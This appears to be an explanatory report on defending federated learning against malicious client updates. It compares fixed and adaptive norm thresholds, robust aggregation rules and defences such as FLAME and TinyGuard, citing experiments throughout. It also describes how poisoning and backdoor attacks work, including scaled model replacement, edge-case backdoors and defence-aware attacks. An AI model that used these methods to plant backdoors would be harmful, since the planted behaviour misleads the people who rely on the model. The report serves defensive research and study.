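# Fixed and adaptive thresholds for detecting malicious updates in federated learning, and the need for clean reference data

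## What does the server see, and what does a threshold do?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many devices or organisations that hold it. A central server coordinates these participants, which are called clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, for data such as typed messages and photographs on phones, which are often private and bulky. Medicine has a similar need because patient records are spread across many health systems that cannot easily pool them (Boutros, 2026, *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*). *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google has used federated learning for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard, the bank WeBank for credit risk, and more than ten pharmaceutical companies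 for drug discovery.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025) presents federated learning as a way to reduce privacy risk, since raw data remains at its source. But because the server cannot inspect the data or watch the training, a malicious client can send back any update it chooses. Some defences limit or reject updates whose size or distance exceeds a threshold. Others compare updates with a small, clean reference dataset held by the server.

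### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has four steps.

1. The server selects some of the clients and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Write this list as *w*.
2. Each selected client trains its copy of the model on its own data and arrives at a slightly different list, *w*ᵢ.
3. The client sends back its update, the difference *g*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ − *w*.
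4. The server combines the updates into one by an aggregation rule and adds the result to the model.

The standard aggregation rule is federated averaging, an average that gives more weight to clients with more training examples. One of the image classifiers that McMahan and colleagues trained had 1,663,370 parameters, so each update was a list of that many numbers. *FedLNS* (2026) notes that an update for today's language models may hold millions or billions of numbers. These lists are nearly all the evidence the server has about a client. Under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, the server sees only the sum of the updates and cannot inspect individual ones.

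### Why a plain average is unsafe

Suppose ten clients with equal weight train a model with a single parameter. Nine honest clients send +1. The tenth wants the average to be −5, so it sends −59:

(9 × 1 − 59) / 10 = −5

The same sum works for any target and for every parameter separately. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general result: if the server uses any weighted sum in which every client has a non-zero weight, one client can make the outcome equal any vector it chooses. ("Byzantine" is the field's usual word for malicious or faulty clients, after a classic problem in distributed computing.)

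The exact calculation requires knowing what the other clients will send. Late in training, though, honest updates are small, so an attacker can approximate it without that knowledge. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who trains a replacement model, takes its difference from the current one, and multiplies this difference by enough to cancel the averaging. The new global model is then close to the attacker's. Random noise can also ruin a model. In *FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026), three of ten clients sent large random noise during the training of a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Under plain averaging, the classifier's accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as guessing.

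Ruining a model in this way is an untargeted attack, meant to cause wrong answers on inputs of every kind. A backdoor attack, which many papers call a targeted attack, preserves ordinary performance and changes the model's behaviour only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Sun and colleagues give the example of a text model that suggests one particular restaurant whenever a user types "my favourite restaurant is". Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of backdoor inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Backdoors are harder to notice because they don't show up in overall accuracy and the operator usually does not know which inputs to test. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) showed that one malicious client could, in a single round, plant a backdoor that worked every time while the model kept its accuracy on the main task.

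### Size, distance and direction

An update is a vector, so it has a length and a direction. Suppose the model has two parameters and an honest client sends the update (3, 4). The norm of this update, its Euclidean length, is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The Euclidean distance between two updates is the norm of their difference. Cosine similarity compares only their directions. It is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their norms. It equals 1 for updates in the same direction, 0 for updates at a right angle and −1 for updates in opposite directions.

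| Another client's update | Norm | Distance from (3, 4) | Cosine similarity with (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 5 | 1.41 | 0.96 |
| (30, 40) | 50 | 45 | 1 |
| (−3, −4) | 5 | 10 | −1 |

The update (4, 3) could easily come from an honest client with slightly different data. The update (30, 40) points in the same direction as the honest update but would dominate an average, and it can be detected only by its norm or distance. The update (−3, −4) is the honest update reversed. Its norm is ordinary, so a limit on norm has no effect on it, but it can be detected by either distance or cosine similarity.

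Distance and cosine similarity, however, require a reference vector. The example assumes that (3, 4) is honest, but on a real server no update is labeled as honest. The server must compare each update with the other clients' updates, with a central value computed from them, or with an update it computes itself by training on reference data. A norm requires no comparison, which is a large part of its appeal.

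### Static and adaptive thresholds

A threshold turns one of these measurements into a decision. A static threshold is fixed before training, while an adaptive threshold is recomputed by the server from the updates it receives. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*.

The server can reject an update that exceeds the limit, so that it contributes nothing, or clip it. Clipping an update *x* at threshold *C* means multiplying it by min(1, *C*/‖*x*‖), where ‖*x*‖ is the norm. With *C* = 5, the update (30, 40) shrinks to (3, 4), while (4, 3) and (−3, −4) are unchanged. Clipping keeps the direction, so an honest client with an unusually large update still contributes, but so does a malicious client, with an update of norm at most *C*.

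The choice of policy matters less than it seems against an attacker who knows the threshold. Sun and colleagues observe that such an attacker will never send an update above it. Either policy then limits the attacker to the influence of an update within the permitted norm.

If a server with an adaptive threshold receives five updates with norms 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3 and 9.0, the median norm is 2.1. The distances from this median are 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 6.9, and their median, called the median absolute deviation, is 0.2. A threshold set at the median norm plus three times this deviation is 2.7, which only the last update exceeds. If all the norms halve later in training, the threshold halves to 1.35. A fixed threshold of 2.7 would then let through an update with a norm more than two and a half times the median.

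*TinyGuard* (2026) applies this formula to an anomaly score that combines several statistics of each update. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) instead computes a threshold on cosine similarity, where low scores are suspicious. It splits the clients' scores into a low and a high group, moves the cut-off to the midpoint between the two group averages, and repeats until the cut-off settles. Both methods still depend on decisions made in advance, since someone has to pick the number of deviations for the first and assume that two groups exist for the second.

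In the literature on attacks, an "adaptive attack" is one whose author knows the defence and tailors updates to it, whether the threshold is static or adaptive. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) uses "adaptive" for the defence in its title and for the adversary in its text. This report uses "adaptive" only for thresholds and calls an attacker who knows the defence a "defence-aware attacker".

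### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Other defences replace the average with a rule less sensitive to extreme values, without setting an explicit limit on update size. Three of them are standard comparisons in nearly every experiment.

- **Coordinate-wise median.** For each parameter separately, the server sorts the values in the clients' updates and takes the middle one. If the values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the average is 22 and the median is 3.
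- **Trimmed mean.** For each parameter, the server removes a set number of the largest values and the same number of the smallest, then averages the rest. Removing one value at each end of the same list leaves 2, 3 and 4, with an average of 3.
- **Krum.** For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, where *n* is the number of clients and *f* the number of malicious ones it expects. The update with the smallest total becomes the aggregate, and the server ignores all the others. A variant, Multi-Krum, keeps several low-scoring updates instead of one.

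Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed the median and the trimmed mean in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, and Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum. Krum's guarantee requires 2*f* + 2 < *n*, so with 20 clients it holds only if at most eight are malicious.

Krum and the trimmed mean both require the operator to estimate how many clients are malicious. Krum takes this number, *f*, as an input, and the trimmed mean is robust only if it removes at least that many values at each end. A low estimate lets malicious values survive, but a high one discards honest updates. In Al-Masri's experiment, Multi-Krum received the true number of attackers, which no real server would know. The trimmed mean reached only 9.6% accuracy against large noise, no better than plain averaging. It presumably removed too few values for three attackers, since removing three at each end would have left only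 values within the range of the honest clients' values. The median doesn't need an estimate, but like every other rule it offers no guarantee once half the clients are malicious.

### Two ways to be wrong

A threshold can admit a malicious update or suppress an honest one, and tightening it makes the first error rarer but the second more common. Federated clients rarely draw their data from the same source. McMahan and colleagues expected from the start that no single user's data would represent the whole population, because people type and photograph different things. This heterogeneity spreads honest updates apart, which makes it harder to set a cut-off comfortably outside them. The most distant update may come from the one client who holds a rare kind of example.

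*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a simple example with 101 honest clients, of whom 51 send −1 and 50 send +1. The true average is about −0.01, but the median is −1, and Krum must return either −1 or +1 because it selects one of the values sent. With either rule, about half the clients have no influence on the result, even though none of them is malicious.

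The same happened when the team trained a real model, a classifier of handwritten digits, across 20 honest clients, with some digits much rarer than others. When every client held a similar mixture, all the rules scored about 98%. When the mixtures differed, plain averaging still reached 98.75%, but Krum fell to 89.90% and the median to 80.36%, because the model learned mainly the most common digits. Centred clipping shrinks outlying updates instead of discarding them, by limiting how far each may lie from a guess of the average, and it lost no accuracy here, scoring 98.78%.

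The clients in Al-Masri's experiment also held differing data. The experiment compared large noise with a stealthy attack, which shifts updates only slightly so that they stay within the natural spread of honest updates.

| Rule (CIFAR-10, 3 of 10 clients malicious) | Accuracy under large noise | Accuracy under stealthy attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 9.4% | 68.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 9.6% | 59.0% |
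| Median | 71.3% | 49.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 72.6% | 38.7% |

Against the stealthy attack, all these defences did worse than no defence. Al-Masri attributes this to the defences suppressing honest but distant clients. These results alone don't distinguish this effect from the harm done by the attack, but the digit experiment, which had no attackers, supports the explanation.

This loss of accuracy does not always occur. *A Comparative Study of Federated Learning Aggregation Strategies* (Makris, Dousis and colleagues, 2026) tested seven rules using ten honest clients and moderately uneven data. The median was the most accurate on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, at 79.2%. On the harder CIFAR-10 it reached only 27.1%, against 32.6% for the averaging variant FedProx. How much accuracy a rule loses evidently depends on the task and on how uneven the data is.

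Heterogeneity also helps the attacker directly, because a wider spread of honest updates leaves more room to hide malicious ones. This is why *ProDiGy* (2025) describes malicious updates as increasingly indistinguishable from honest ones. Even after a perfect filter removes the malicious clients, the remaining ones may hold too few examples of some categories, as *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) points out.

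One remedy is to make the updates more alike before judging them. In the bucketing method of Karimireddy and colleagues, the server shuffles the updates into small groups, averages each group, and applies the median or Krum to the averages. With 20 clients in pairs, this gives ten averages that differ less than the original updates. But two malicious clients, 10% of the total, can contaminate up to two of the ten averages, or 20%. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that mixing of this kind adds computation and can lower the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of malicious clients at which a method can no longer bound the damage.

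## How does a fixed norm threshold work, and what can it stop?

The simplest threshold defence, called norm bounding or norm clipping, limits only the norm of each update. The server chooses a number *M* before training and clips every update to a norm of at most *M* before averaging. The usual formula divides an update *x* by max(1, ‖*x*‖/*M*), so with *M* = 3 the server divides an update of norm 12 by 4.

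Sun and colleagues proposed a fixed norm threshold, *M*, to defend against backdoors in federated learning. They began by rejecting updates whose norm exceeds *M*, then assumed that the attacker knows *M*. Under that assumption, rejection and clipping limit the attacker equally. If *M* is 3, rejection removes an update of norm 12 and clipping scales it down to norm 3, but the attacker could have sent the scaled-down update in the first place. The choice still matters to honest clients, because rejection would discard their longest updates.

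### How far one client can push the model

Suppose 30 clients with equal weight take part in a round and *M* = 3. The average is the sum of the clipped updates divided by 30, so one attacker can move it by at most 3/30 = 0.1 from where it would be if that client had sent all zeros. In general, *f* malicious clients out of *n* can move the average by at most *fM*/*n*.

With unequal weights, each client can contribute at most its share of the total weight times *M*. Federated averaging bases this share on the number of examples the client reports, which the server cannot check. A client that falsely claims enough examples to get a tenth of the total weight could contribute 0.3 instead of 0.1.

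These limits are exact for a single round, but the damage over a whole training run depends on how much of each push remains in the next round. Over 100 rounds, pushes of 0.1 in the same direction add up to 10. If every push is at a right angle to all the others, the total is only √100 × 0.1 = 1. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) attributes the limited effect of earlier attacks to this kind of inconsistency, in which entries of the malicious updates change sign from one round to the next. Honest clients' updates also counteract the attack whenever their data contradicts what the attacker is training the model to do.

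### The experiment on handwritten digits

Sun and colleagues tested the defence on images of digits written by 3,383 people, with roughly 100 images per person. Each person was one client, and the server selected 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s as 1s only when they came from 30 chosen writers, about 300 images in all. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled images of the same kind. One attacker took part in every round, which corresponds to 3.3% of all clients being malicious.

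This attacker knew *M*. To replace the model, it had to multiply its intended change by 30 to cancel the averaging, so the change could have a norm of at most *M*/30 before scaling. It trained a copy of the model on the backdoor, pulled the result back to within that distance of the current model, and repeated both steps several times. This procedure is called projected gradient descent.

| Bound *M* | Largest change by the attacker per round | Effect on the backdoor |
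|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | Largely prevented it, with almost no loss on the main task |
| 5 | 0.17 | Did not prevent it |
| 10 | 0.33 | Did not prevent it |

In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had norms below 2, so a bound of 3 left nearly all of them unchanged and ordinary accuracy barely fell. The bound could not be much higher, however, because 5 was already too loose.

At that bound, adding a little random noise to every parameter weakened the backdoor further and slightly reduced accuracy. The technique comes from differential privacy, which hides any one person's influence on a model by clipping updates and adding noise. Sun and colleagues used less noise than privacy would normally require. They set it at 0.025, which they call the variance in the text and the standard deviation in a figure. If 0.025 is the variance, the noise is about six times larger than if it is the standard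 deviation.

They did not say how to choose *M* or the amount of noise, and named learning these values as an open problem. Later experiments by Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, show that a bound that works in one setting can fail in another. Their attacker also took part in every round. On the same kind of digit data, a bound of 1.0 stopped a backdoor that turned ordinary 7s into 1s, a bound of 10 was too loose, and a bound of 0.1 slowed learning because honest clients had to shrink their updates too much. On CIFAR-10, with a different network, 5.0 worked, 30 was too loose, and the 1.0 that had worked for digits was too tight. Any fixed bound also becomes looser relative to honest updates as they shrink during training. Allouah and colleagues have proved that clipping at a fixed threshold can make an aggregation rule lose its robustness guarantee.

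A fixed bound works best against a sudden attack. Lycklama and colleagues had a single client attack in one early round, multiplying its update by 30 on the digit data and by 100 on CIFAR-10. Without a bound, this planted the backdoor. A bound of 4.0 on the digit data and 5.0 on CIFAR-10 prevented it, even when the attacker used any of three methods adapted to the bound.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

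Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues replied to Sun and colleagues in *Attack of the Tails* (2020). The digit attack had tried to change the model's answer on 7s, which many honest clients also had in their data. Wang and colleagues instead chose inputs that hardly any client would have. They labelled photos of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s, and positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. They call these edge-case backdoors.

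In the test with the planes, the server selected ten of 200 clients per round, and one attacker appeared every tenth round. The backdoor took hold despite norm clipping, both when the attacker kept its updates within the bound and when it ran the normal training procedure on a mixture of ordinary and mislabelled images. Each malicious update changed the model only slightly, but almost nothing in the honest clients' data counteracted the changes, so they accumulated.

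Another test supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues gave half of the plane images, correctly labelled, to about 2% of the honest clients. The attack weakened but still worked fairly well, and it weakened further when honest clients held 90% of the images.

A theorem in the same paper suggests why a small change to the model can be enough. Suppose that altering each of *k* chosen inputs by at most ε can make a network misclassify them. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. Then, under a condition on the network's internal activations, changing the weights of one layer can produce the same errors on the unaltered inputs. The required change has norm at most ε√*k*/ρ, where ρ measures how distinct the inputs' activations are at that layer. The theorem also gives a lower limit on the change, which cannot be small if the backdoor inputs closely resemble ordinary inputs that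 the model must still classify correctly. This fits the contrast between ordinary 7s and unfamiliar ones. The theorem proves that a suitable change exists, but not that an attacker can find it or that its norm is within a particular *M*.

Noise blocked the plane backdoor, but it also caused errors that are hard to see in the average accuracy. As Wang and colleagues increased the noise, the model became worse at recognising planes in general, and worse still at recognising correctly labelled Southwest planes. Clients with unusual but genuine data would be affected most.

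Lycklama and colleagues compared backdoors on common and rare inputs, with one attacker in every round and a bound of 1.5 times the median norm. The backdoor on common inputs succeeded less than 10% of the time. On rare inputs, success reached 50% after 75 rounds for digits and after 500 rounds for CIFAR-10. A single malicious update still failed on rare inputs, so the attacker had to participate repeatedly.

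An attacker can also create rare inputs instead of looking for natural ones. When Lycklama and colleagues added a small pixel pattern to ordinary images, attacks that had failed began to succeed. The model also memorised images of pure random noise in fewer than 100 rounds. The researchers conclude that no norm bound could prevent this kind of attack without also preventing the model from learning legitimate rare cases. The evidence supports this conclusion, because an honest client with unusual data would teach the model in the same way.

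### How many clients can an attacker control?

Since *f* malicious clients can contribute *fM*/*n*, any norm bound fails if the attacker controls enough clients. In Lycklama and colleagues' digit experiment, the backdoor on ordinary 7s almost never succeeded with two attackers among 30 clients, but succeeded more than half the time with eight. *Power to the Clients* (2025) reports the same pattern for an attack in which clients try to overpower everyone else's contribution. Clipping stopped one such client but failed once the colluding clients formed a majority.

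Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that most research assumes far too many attackers. Leading attack papers assume the attacker controls up to 25% of clients. For Google's keyboard, which has about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. The paper puts the realistic maximum at 0.1% of clients for an attacker who can only tamper with the data on a device, and at 0.01% for one who takes over the device and sends arbitrary updates.

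The argument is largely about cost. Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000, which at an estimated price of about $25 each comes to $2.5 million. The attacker must then avoid detection and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Anyone with that much access to people's phones could make money more directly, for example by stealing bank logins.

Random selection of clients dilutes the attack further. If the server selects 50 clients per round, about 99.5% of rounds contain no attacker when 0.01% of clients are malicious, and about 60% when 1% are.

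In experiments on three datasets, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that norm bounding lost less than one percentage point of accuracy with up to 1% of clients malicious. When they ran a persistent attack for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious, accuracy fell by less than 5% under norm bounding and was unaffected under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. Norm bounding requires little more computation from the server than plain averaging. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, which requires heavy computation when a round may include 5,000 clients.

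These experiments address only part of the objection from *Attack of the Tails*, because they cover only untargeted attacks. A backdoor on rare inputs leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged, so an accuracy loss of less than one point is not evidence that the backdoor failed. The argument about how many clients an attacker can control applies better to backdoors. Wang and colleagues say their attacks work when 0.5–1% of clients are malicious, several times the 0.1% limit for tampering with data. Lycklama and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need more than 1% of clients to take part persistently, which in a large deployment means hundreds of thousands of devices.

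Wang and colleagues also tested the plane backdoor with one attacker every 100 rounds. With ten clients per round, that is 0.1% of updates. They report that even very infrequent attacks gradually inserted the backdoor if training ran long enough, although this test apparently had no norm bound. None of these papers tests whether a fixed bound would stop such a slow attack over many thousands of rounds.

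#### Small federations and fake accounts

The argument from cost depends on having very many clients. If 20 hospitals train a model together, they normally all take part in every round, and one compromised hospital is 5% of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that such organisations have contracts and professionally maintained systems, which makes a lasting takeover unlikely. That may well be true, but the protection then comes from the hospitals' own security rather than the norm bound. If a takeover does happen, a few malicious clients may be enough to break a defence. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed defence-aware attacks that broke 13 defences of various kinds with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and in some cases with only one. These attacks rely on the strong assumption that the attacker sees every honest update before sending its own.

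The low percentages also assume that an attacker cannot create clients at will. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, distinguish real devices taken over by an attacker from fake clients the attacker creates. They accept that Google's keyboard and Apple's Siri have protection against mass fake accounts, but argue that applications built on third-party software may not.

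Their cost estimate assumes that hijacking a device costs $1 and that one in 100 hijacked devices has the target application with real data, so a compromised client with real data costs $100 and a fake one costs $1. They also tested a hybrid attack, which trains an image generator on data from a few compromised clients and uses the generated images to help craft more damaging updates for the fake clients to send. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with *M* = 0.5 and 10% of clients malicious.

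| Malicious clients | Cost | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | $112 | 52.5% |
| 1 compromised, 110 fake | $111 | 49.5% |
| 5 compromised, 106 fake | $500 | 44.8% |
| 100 compromised | $10,000 | 41.7% |

For comparison, a similar network under norm bounding reached 86.6% accuracy without an attack in experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues. The attack may not account for the whole gap, because the set-ups differ and a bound as tight as 0.5 may have slowed learning. Changing the bound made only a modest difference. On handwritten characters with 30% of clients compromised, lowering *M* from 2.0 to 0.5 reduced the accuracy loss from 34.6 to 29.9 points.

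#### A test under realistic conditions

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct recent test of the dispute in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. They agree with Shejwalkar and colleagues on method, and point out that many attack papers let the attacker take part in every round or in several consecutive rounds. If the server picks 10% of clients at random each round, a given client has only a 0.001% chance of being chosen in five particular consecutive rounds.

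Chen and colleagues ran six backdoor attacks on image, text and tabular data, with 100 clients of varying speed and reliability. The server selected ten clients at random each round, and 1–10% of all clients were malicious. They averaged the attacks' success rate over the last tenth of training because the final round alone could coincide with a brief peak.

Under these conditions the attacks became much less reliable. Adding attackers did not always make an attack more successful. One attack did well on a dataset of shopping records only at a setting where the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed, which an operator would notice. Several attacks still succeeded on CIFAR-10 and on two text datasets. Wang and colleagues' edge-case attack was consistently effective on one of the tabular datasets, where three of the other attacks were far weaker.

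These results only partly resolve the disagreement. Random selection weakens many backdoors, as Shejwalkar and colleagues would expect, but backdoors on rare inputs are among those that survive. However, Chen and colleagues used plain averaging with no norm bound, so they did not measure how much a bound would have helped. The smallest malicious share they tested, 1%, is also ten times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for tampering with data, and 100 times their limit for a full takeover.

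Plain averaging was chosen to match practice. Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 federated learning platforms and found that only three list a defence against malicious updates, in each case Krum or a related rule. Twelve support differential privacy, which in federated learning usually starts by clipping each update. Many operators may therefore already be able to impose a norm bound.

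## Does a threshold learned from the updates protect better?

A fixed norm threshold works only if its value is suitable, and the suitable value changes between tasks and between rounds. A learned threshold is set from the updates themselves, so the operator doesn't have to search for a good value. In the few experiments that compare the two directly, learned thresholds beat poorly chosen fixed ones. There is less evidence that they beat a well-chosen fixed threshold, and most of it comes from training on very uneven data.

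### Why one value stops fitting

The size of an honest update depends on the model, the amount of data on each device and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. In *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019) measured the norms of updates on six public federated learning tasks. Excluding the smallest and largest tenth of updates, these norms ranged from 0.22 on one task to 135 on another. The bound of 3 that stopped a backdoor in Sun and colleagues' digit experiment would have left most updates unchanged on five of these tasks, but would have shrunk nearly every update at least fivefold on the sixth.

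Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, also found that the average norm of honest updates fell during training on three datasets. This is expected, since a model that already fits the data gives each client less to correct. An operator could plan for the decline by lowering the threshold on a preset schedule. Andrew and colleagues cite earlier work on a language model in which a single reduction partway through training raised accuracy, but they point out that a good schedule is even harder to guess than a good fixed value.

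Norms don't always fall, and an attack can keep them high. Allouah and colleagues measured honest clients' norms while three of 15 clients trained on false labels, and found larger norms when the honest clients' data differed more. They attribute this to the attack, which does more harm in that case. The model stays wrong for longer, so honest clients keep sending large corrections. A server can't plan for this because it has no access to the clients' data and can't observe the attack in advance.

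*An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (2026) notes that different layers of a network can have very different norms, even within one update. It therefore sets a separate threshold for every client, round and layer, equal to the median norm over that client's own training examples. This privacy method would not restrain a malicious client, because each client computes its own threshold.

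Fixed thresholds remain in use despite these problems. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), a design for banks and hospitals, clips every client's update to the same fixed norm before applying a trimmed mean.

### Ten updates under five rules

Suppose a server receives ten updates with norms 1.6, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.4, 2.9, 9 and 9, and the two 9s come from malicious clients. The table compares a fixed threshold of 3 with four learned ones. The fourth column shows what happens if the honest norms later shrink to a quarter of their size while the malicious ones stay at 9.

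| Rule | Threshold | Norms above it | Threshold after the honest norms shrink | What the operator sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 3 | 9, 9 | 3 | The threshold itself |
| Median norm | 2.15 | 2.2, 2.4, 2.9, 9, 9 | 0.54 | Nothing |
| Median plus three deviations | 3.05 | 9, 9 | 0.76 | The number of deviations |
| Quantile tracking, aimed at the median | 2.13 | 2.2, 2.4, 2.9, 9, 9 | 0.55, after a delay | The quantile, a step size and a starting value |
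| Adaptive Robust Clipping | 2.4 | 2.9, 9, 9 | 0.6 | The number of malicious clients, here 2 |

The median is 2.15, halfway between 2.1 and 2.2, and the median absolute deviation is 0.3. A threshold three deviations above the median is therefore 2.15 + 0.9 = 3.05. Here the fixed threshold does as well as the learned one.

Once honest updates shrink to a typical norm of about 0.51, a fixed threshold of 3 admits an update with about six times that norm. If the server clips and then takes a plain average, the two malicious clients can together move the average by 2 × 3/10 = 0.6, which is more than the norm of a typical honest update. Under the median rule, they can move it by about 0.11.

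All the learned rules depend on assumptions. Those based on the median need an honest majority, even though the operator does not set this as a parameter.

### The median norm in FLAME

FLAME defends against backdoors in three steps, which the server carries out in each round. One step clips updates at the median norm.

1. It compares the directions of the clients' models, pair by pair, using cosine similarity. A clustering algorithm then looks for one dense group containing more than half of the clients, and the server rejects every model outside it.
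2. It computes the norms of all the updates, including the rejected ones, and takes their median, *S*.
3. It clips the accepted updates to norm *S* and averages them with equal weights.
4. It adds random noise to every parameter of the new model, with standard deviation λ*S*, where λ is a small number set in advance.

The clustering step compares the direction of updates, which a norm threshold does not measure. Earlier methods split the updates into two groups and rejected the smaller one. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this discards honest clients when nobody is attacking, and that an attacker can defeat it by having some clients send very unusual updates. Those updates form the smaller group, which leaves the other malicious updates in the same group as the honest ones.

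The median includes the rejected updates because the clustering may have rejected honest clients by mistake. If more than half of all clients are honest, the median lies between the smallest and largest honest norms, though not necessarily near the middle of that range.

Clipping at the median shrinks about half of the updates in every round, whether or not anyone is attacking. In the ten-norm example, it shortens three honest updates, the longest by about a quarter. Clipping doesn't change their directions, so the harm is usually mild.

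Nguyen and colleagues compared the median with two fixed thresholds on network traffic from household devices. The backdoor in this test made the model classify malware traffic as normal.

| Threshold | Backdoor | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0% success | 0% |
| Fixed at 10 | 100% success once at least 35% of the attackers' training data was poisoned | Not the problem at this setting |
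| Median norm | 0% success | Remained high |

As in Lycklama and colleagues' tests, one fixed threshold was too tight and another too loose. But the two values differ by a factor of 20, and the experiment doesn't show how a threshold of 2 or 3 would have performed. It supports using the median as a safe default, but doesn't show that the median is better than a tuned fixed threshold.

Another test on CIFAR-10 compared FLAME with a defense that combined a fixed threshold of 1.0, fixed noise and a simpler clustering method. The backdoor succeeded 51.9% of the time against the simpler defense and 0% of the time against FLAME. Ordinary accuracy was 60.2% with the simpler defense and 89.9% with FLAME. Because the clustering, the threshold and the noise all differed, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold.

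Another test added FLAME's components one at a time, with 40 of 100 clients malicious. With noise alone, the server needed a standard deviation of 0.10 to remove the backdoor, which cut ordinary accuracy to 54.2%. After clustering, a standard deviation of 0.01 was enough, and accuracy was 80.5%. Clipping at the learned threshold then raised accuracy to 100%, but clustering and noise had already removed the backdoor.

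The complete FLAME defense did well in its authors' tests. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of clients malicious, it reduced one backdoor's success rate from 81.9% to 0%, with accuracy at 91.9%, compared with 92.2% without an attack. Conventional clipping and noise also removed this backdoor, but accuracy fell to 78.9%. Against the rare-input backdoor from *Attack of the Tails*, which had survived fixed norm clipping, FLAME cut the success rate from 42.8% to 4.0%, but accuracy fell from 84.3% to 79.3%.

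The amount of noise is set less automatically than the threshold. Nguyen and colleagues used λ = 0.001 for images and text and 0.01 for network traffic. They derive λ from differential privacy, arguing that a sufficiently private model cannot contain a backdoor. They prove the link between an update's size and the noise it requires only for linear models. Differential privacy measures the possible leak with a number, ε, which is smaller when the model is more private. Their values of ε ran from 395 to 4,191, while Andrew and colleagues aimed for 5. A guarantee with ε in the hundreds is practically meaningless, so the support for these noise levels comes from the experiments.

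#### Variants of the median rule

A malicious update clipped to the median can still be longer than many honest ones. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) therefore uses the median only to decide which updates to clip, and shrinks those to the smallest norm received. In the ten-norm example, the five updates above 2.15 would all shrink to 1.6. This limits attackers more tightly, but leaves the longest honest updates shorter than those just below the median. A single client could also shrink half of the updates to almost nothing by sending an update of almost zero length.

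Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework*, set each round's threshold to the median norm of the previous round, but never below a minimum chosen in advance. Their clients clip at this threshold during training to limit the size of each step. A lower threshold leads to smaller updates, which in turn lower the next threshold, and the minimum stops it from falling further. Wang, Ma and colleagues warn that thresholds estimated from noisy and biased norms can oscillate or drift. Their aim is privacy, however, and they test no malicious clients.

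### Median plus a multiple of the deviation

A threshold at the median classifies half of the updates as too long. Adding a multiple of the median absolute deviation raises the threshold to allow for ordinary variation, and raises it further when honest clients differ more. In the ten-norm example, this rule classifies none of the eight honest updates as too long.

In *TinyGuard*, the server applies the rule to an anomaly score, which it computes from a short list of statistics called the update's fingerprint:

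- three measures of size, namely the Euclidean norm, the sum of absolute values and the largest absolute value
- each layer's share of the total norm
- the mean, variance and skewness of the entries
- the share of entries that are almost zero
- how much of the total size the few largest entries account for

The server takes the median of each statistic across clients, and an update's score is the distance of its fingerprint from these medians. It rejects an update whose score exceeds the median score by more than λ deviations, where λ is usually between 2 and 3. (This λ has nothing to do with the noise setting in FLAME.)

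The paper's formula for the distance adds these statistics without first putting them on a common scale. In an update of 220,000 numbers, as in one of the paper's test cases, the sum of absolute values can be hundreds of times the Euclidean norm, while the share of near-zero entries cannot exceed 1. Unless the implementation rescales the statistics, the score will mostly reflect the overall size of the update.

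With 10 of 50 clients malicious, *TinyGuard* averaged 96.7% accuracy on handwritten digits across four attacks, compared with 95.9% for the trimmed mean and 75.8% for Krum. On three tests with small vision transformers, a newer type of image model, the trimmed mean beat *TinyGuard* by 0.5 to 2.6 points. The paper accordingly presents speed as the method's main advantage. It doesn't compare the method with a fixed threshold, so these results don't show whether learning the threshold helped.

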